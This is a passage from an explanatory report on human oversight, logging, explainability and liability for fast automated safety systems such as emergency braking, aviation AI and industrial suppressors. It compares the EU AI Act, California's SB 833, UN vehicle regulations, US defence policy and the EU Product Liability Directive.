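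Certifiers have long lacked a reliable way to tell whether an explanation is correct. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that a precise and correct explanation would let authorities properly understand a system's design when they assess it, but that there were still no concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct. The tests above can expose bad explanations, but they do not fully solve this problem.

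### Records for reconstructing a decision

Even a perfect explanation method is useless if nobody kept the inputs. To replay the false activation under the bridge, investigators would need several kinds of record:

- **Sensor data from before and during the braking,** including the camera images and radar echoes. Without these, nobody can remove the shadow or the echo and run the model again.
- **The exact software version and settings.** An update after the crash may make the fault disappear from the replay.
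- **Internal outputs,** such as the obstacle score and the system's estimate of where the object was. These show whether the learned model or the programmed braking rule went wrong.
- **Commands and the vehicle's response,** because a correct command may have met a faulty brake.
- **Human inputs,** such as pedal and steering movements, and what the screen displayed at the time.

All of these records need a common clock. If the camera's clock is 0.2 seconds off, a car at 50 km/h appears almost 3 metres from where it was. A similar error between the pedal and brake records could make it look as if the driver braked before the machine did.

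Cars can carry two kinds of recorder with narrower purposes. The table compares event data recorders under American rules with the data storage that UN Regulation No. 157 requires for automated lane keeping.

| | Event data recorder | Storage for automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How did the car move before and during the crash? | Was the system or the driver in control? |
| What starts a record | A sufficiently severe impact | Events such as activation, a takeover request or an emergency manoeuvre |
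| Typical contents | Speed, accelerator position, brake use and crash forces | The type of event, its time and the software version |
| Time resolution | Originally two readings a second for the 5 seconds before a crash; a 2024 rule extends this to ten a second for 20 seconds | Times to the nearest second |
| What is missing | What the sensors detected | What the sensors detected |

Neither recorder would show why the car braked under the bridge. If the car behind had stopped in time, the event data recorder might have kept nothing, even though engineers could have learned just as much from the false activation.

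In the school bus incident in Austin, described earlier, the remote assistant's recorded answer explains why the Waymo car drove on, but not why the assistant was wrong. To find out, investigators would need the images that appeared on the assistant's screen, with their exact times, and probably an interview with the assistant.

Operators of industrial plants have similar needs. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when people cannot understand how a model makes decisions, they find it harder to audit the model or correct its errors, and the plant may take longer to recover. The agencies advise operators to request clear documentation of the decision process along with the model's outputs. That documentation should include the original readings, since a written reason alone may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

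### EASA's provisions for developers and investigators

EASA's 2024 concept paper has provisions on "development and post-ops" explainability for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, separate from its guidance on explanations for pilots and controllers. EASA expects to apply the development and post-ops provisions at every level of automation, with requirements that depend mainly on how serious a failure would be.

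Developers should first list the people other than the system's users who need explanations, and describe their roles and expertise. They should then establish what each group needs and document how they will provide it. At a minimum, the explanations should help clarify how inputs lead to outputs, detect remaining bias and show that the model has no unintended behaviours. EASA distinguishes explanations of the model itself from explanations of individual outputs, much as McDermid and colleagues do.

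EASA regards sound data, training and testing as a prerequisite for explanation, which cannot replace them, because an explanation has little basis without confidence in the model's performance. It also acknowledges that these steps may not make the inner design of a complex neural network sufficiently transparent, and expects research to produce better methods.

During operation, the system should also check that its inputs stay within the conditions its developers designed it for, that its outputs stay within set performance limits and that its confidence in them is high enough. EASA wants the results of all three checks recorded. These records could show investigators that an aircraft had left the conditions covered by its tests. But a model can be highly confident and wrong, so a normal confidence reading would not rule out a fault.

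EASA wants the recordings to help operators monitor safety in daily use, developers look for unexpected behaviour or gradual changes in the inputs, and official investigators reconstruct accidents. Recording should start no later than the AI system does and continue until the AI system stops. The recordings would therefore include a false activation that harmed nobody, unlike those from a car's event data recorder.

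Records for accident investigation should allow investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and see when cooperation between the system and its user broke down. EASA says this may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. The preliminary account of the Austin incident lacks this kind of evidence. On an aircraft, the data must be stored in a memory unit that can survive a crash, and investigators must have the tools to retrieve and read it.

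These provisions cover records more thoroughly than they cover faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects what the model computes. EASA suggests saliency maps and local approximations for explaining image recognition, but its explainability objectives set no test that such explanations must pass. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask what documents, test evidence and audit access they need, what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. In answering the last question, an authority could decide to have someone other than the developer check whether the explanations are faithful.

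## What the law requires

Several sets of rules govern automated decisions in life-safety systems. The European Union has a general law on AI. Cars, aircraft and weapons have their own rules, and most of these apply whether a system uses machine learning or conventional logic. A rule may require human approval, supervision, a stop control, an explanation or a record. The table compares five of the main rules.

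| Rule | Approval before acting | Supervision or stop control | Explanation | Record | Allowance for limited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for remote biometric identification | Both, as far as appropriate | Enough to interpret the output | Automatic logs | Not explicit, but oversight must suit the context |
| California's SB 833 (never enacted) | Yes, with an exception | Real-time monitoring | None | Annual assessment | Periodic review where approval is "substantially disruptive" |
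| UN Regulation No. 157, automated lane keeping | No | The driver can take over | A takeover request | Times of key events | Normally at least 10 seconds for a takeover, but immediate action in an emergency |
| UN Regulation No. 152, emergency braking | No | The driver can interrupt the braking | A collision warning | None | The warning may come late if the danger appears late |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | No | Courts can require understandable evidence | Disclosure of existing evidence | Not relevant, because it applies after the harm |

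### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its definition of AI covers machines that infer from their input how to generate outputs (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a conventional airbag or relief valve falls outside the definition.

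A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft guidance, gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Annex I lists laws on particular products. An AI system is high-risk if a product covered by these laws needs a third-party assessment and the system is either that product or a safety component of it.

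The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone.

The amendment also delayed the high-risk duties, including the oversight requirements, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

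| Example using a learned model | Place in the Act | Do the oversight duties apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in a power or water supply | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Software that ranks emergency patients | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Drug pump that needs a third-party assessment | Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Factory machine | Annex I, Section B | No, but machinery law must contain matching duties by 2 August 2028 |
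| Car, train or aircraft | Annex I, Section B | No, and the laws for these products will add similar duties "in due course" |
| Weapon used only by the military | Excluded | No |

The Act therefore does not govern when a car may brake by itself. The 2026 amendment moved factory machines from Section A to Section B.

Older designs also get a lasting exemption. If a manufacturer first sells a pump model in July 2028, it can keep selling that model for years without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

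### Article 14 and a machine that cannot wait

Equipment that suppresses dust explosions in a grain mill is a hard case for Article 14 of the Act, which deals with human oversight. When a detector senses the first rise in pressure, the equipment injects a powder within a fraction of a second to smother the flame. Such equipment normally uses conventional logic. If a manufacturer replaced the detection rule with a learned model, Article 14 would apply directly, because Section A of Annex I lists the European law on equipment for explosive atmospheres.

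The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". This wording refers to the period of use, not to each decision. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Making the suppressor wait for approval would defeat that aim, because the mill would explode before anyone answered.

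The third paragraph requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The manufacturer can build them into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out. For the suppressor, the measures could include limits on the types of dust, regular inspections and a rule that the mill stops if a sensor fails.

The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

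| Ability | What it could mean for the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know which dusts the model has been tested on, and check the condition of its sensors |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Do not assume that a long quiet period proves the detector works |
| Interpret the output correctly | Tell a real discharge from a sensor fault when reading the log |
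| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Shut the mill and leave the suppressor off; nobody can take back powder already released |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the mill first, then disable the suppressor |

The fourth ability is the best argument that Article 14 requires a chance to intervene in every decision, because people must be able to use it "in any particular situation". But the words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list. The fifth paragraph also shows that legislators required approval explicitly when they wanted it. At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 has no similar rule for safety functions.

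The better reading of Article 14 is that a machine may act without a person's approval, but its manufacturer must still provide human oversight at other times. No court has yet tested this reading. Article 14 doesn't mention reaction time, so a manufacturer has to argue from the phrase "context of use" that a person could not have intervened.

The stop clause is harder to apply to the pump that maintains a patient's blood pressure, because the pump has no reliable safe state. The clause allows a "similar procedure" instead of a stop button, so the manufacturer could offer the imperfect fallback described earlier, in which the pump continues at the last approved rate and alerts a nurse.

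A bigger weakness is that Article 14 does not specify how well oversight has to work. A manufacturer could warn users about automation bias in the manual and still sell a system whose errors those users rarely catch. Technical standards could set a measurable test, but their delay was one reason for postponing the duties.

### Logs and explanations under the Act

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Manufacturers and users must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article does not generally require them to save every sensor reading, so investigators could learn from a log when the suppressor fired but be unable to replay the decision.

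Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The instructions must cover a system's accuracy, its known risks, the oversight measures and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. A hospital would receive this information before using a pump, which is useful when an emergency leaves no time for an explanation.

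Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation, but it covers few life-safety systems. It applies when an organisation makes a decision that is based on the output of an Annex III system and significantly affects someone, so a patient whom emergency software ranked too low might be able to demand an explanation from the hospital. The article does not cover critical infrastructure or Annex I products, so a patient harmed by a pump could not use it.

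### California's attempt to require approval

California came closer to requiring human approval of every action. In February 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 as a statement of intent to ban AI from planning or carrying out actions on critical infrastructure without human oversight. By the spring, the bill required state agencies to monitor such AI in real time and to approve any plan or action before the AI carried it out (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025).

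That version had a narrow, time-based exception for an existing automated system if oversight would cause "an immediate pause that would destabilize that system". The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in June 2025. In July, the Assembly replaced the exception and removed an AI incident reporting scheme, which had been the main concern of the bill's industry opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025).

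AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025) contains the final text. If an agency's oversight staff determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system", the agency had to review the system's actions periodically instead. This exception covered both new and existing systems. It replaced only the approval requirement, so someone still had to monitor the AI in real time.

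An exception like this was necessary. If a state agency's AI made 10,000 small adjustments a day to the gates of its dams and canals, approving them at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours of work a day. Periodically reviewing a random sample takes much less time, and if 1 per cent of the adjustments are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

But the exception was too loose. It depended on disruption to the AI system, not on danger to people, and the agency's own staff decided whether it applied. In place of approval, the bill required only periodic reviews and did not say how often they had to take place. It did not require a stop control or preset limits, which can still protect people when approval is too slow. An agency could have complied by having someone watch a fast system with no way to stop it.

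The bill never became law. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 833* (2025) estimated that the bill might cost state agencies a total of tens of millions of dollars a year. The committee set the bill aside in August 2025 and took it up again a year later, after the bill's own compliance deadline had passed. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists the result as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. The *Legislative Update* (2026) from CSAC, the association of California's counties, explains that bills held at that stage were "effectively dead" because the session ended on 31 August.

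McNerney had also proposed a narrower bill, SB 1011, for AI in electricity and gas utilities. SB 833 would have covered those utilities only if a state agency ran them. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, reports that SB 1011 would have required people in the loop for high-risk decisions. McNerney asked to move the bill to the inactive file in May 2026, the last action listed in LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

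### Aviation rules in preparation

The AI Act's requirements apply to aviation indirectly. Under the Act, the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the part of the Act that contains Article 14, but it is not yet binding.

EASA classifies AI from Level 1 (assistance) to Level 3 (advanced automation), but being assigned a level does not permit a system to operate. The draft third issue of EASA's concept paper is guidance, not law. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August 2026 and plans to consolidate the guidance next.

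Level 3 includes operations with no user present, which is in tension with Article 14's requirement that people oversee a system while it is in use. The Commission can avoid a direct conflict because it must take Article 14 into account but need not copy it. It could, for example, accept preset limits and fleet-wide monitoring.

EASA told aviation authorities in September 2026 that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It proposes that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By the same reasoning, a function that runs too fast for anyone to verify should need stronger evidence before it enters service.

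### Rules for automated driving and braking

UN vehicle regulations, which the EU and many countries apply, address timing more directly than the AI Act does. Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane and control their speed by themselves on motorways, at up to 130 km/h. When the driver must take over, the car issues a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before starting a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as slowing to a stop.

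Ten seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres, is well above the average takeover time in the studies described earlier. But some drivers in those studies took longer to respond or to steer steadily, so the regulation is right to require a fallback that works without the driver.

If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver to respond. The driver can normally override the system by steering, braking or accelerating, but the regulation lets the car reduce or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision, which Inagaki and Sheridan call hard protection.

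UN Regulation No. 152 on emergency braking keeps the driver on the loop. The car brakes without the driver's permission, but the driver must be able to interrupt the braking, for instance by pressing the accelerator hard. This override is of limited use against a false activation, because the car may lose most of its speed before the driver can respond.

The American standard, FMVSS No. 127, focuses on test results. NHTSA's 2024 rule requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The rule set a main deadline of September 2029. A carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The UN regulation requires a car to avoid a stationary vehicle only up to about 40 km/h, and allows an impact at reduced speed above that.

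The machine must decide earlier at the higher speed. With braking of 8 m/s², a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 40 km/h but 48 metres from 62 mph (about 100 km/h). To avoid a collision, it must start braking at least 0.7 seconds before it would reach the obstacle in the first case and 1.7 seconds before in the second. At 1.7 seconds, an attentive driver may still be planning to steer round the obstacle.

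The American standard also tests for false activations. In one test the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. These are sensible choices, since metal in the road is known to cause false radar alarms. But a car that passes both tests could still brake falsely once in every 1,000 harmless encounters, so regulators also need defect reports from real traffic.

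### Defence against fast attacks

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve every shot. Senior officials must normally review such weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised systems from that review, including those that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical attacks or attacks by many weapons at once. The exemption applies whether or not a system uses machine learning. Exempt systems may target objects such as missiles but not people, and an operator must still be able to stop an engagement. The Patriot incidents showed that this power helps only if the operator can recognise a mistake in time.

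### Proving that a product was defective

When a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the injured person may have to prove that it was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes this easier. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

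In the earlier example, a car braked under a railway bridge, the car behind hit it, and a passenger was injured. If the passenger presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the obstacle score and the software version. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a file of unlabelled sensor data may not be enough.

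The directive then allows courts to presume some of what the passenger would otherwise have to prove:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
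| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for learned models. The passenger might need to show only that the lane was clear, the car braked hard and a defect was the likely reason. They would not have to explain how the network combined a shadow with a radar echo. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption, for example with records showing that a child had run into the road.

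A manufacturer cannot disclose data that the car did not keep, such as camera images, but the gap may help the passenger argue that proof is excessively difficult. The directive therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records, because without them they may be unable to show that the machine was right.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law excludes this defence. The test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the manufacturer did not know about it. A company could hardly use this defence for false braking over steel drain covers, since carmakers already know that metal in the road can cause radar errors.

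The manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the passenger by arguing that the driver should have overridden the brakes. Under the directive, another person's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim when a defect also contributed to the damage. The manufacturer may still try to recover part of the money from the driver under national law.
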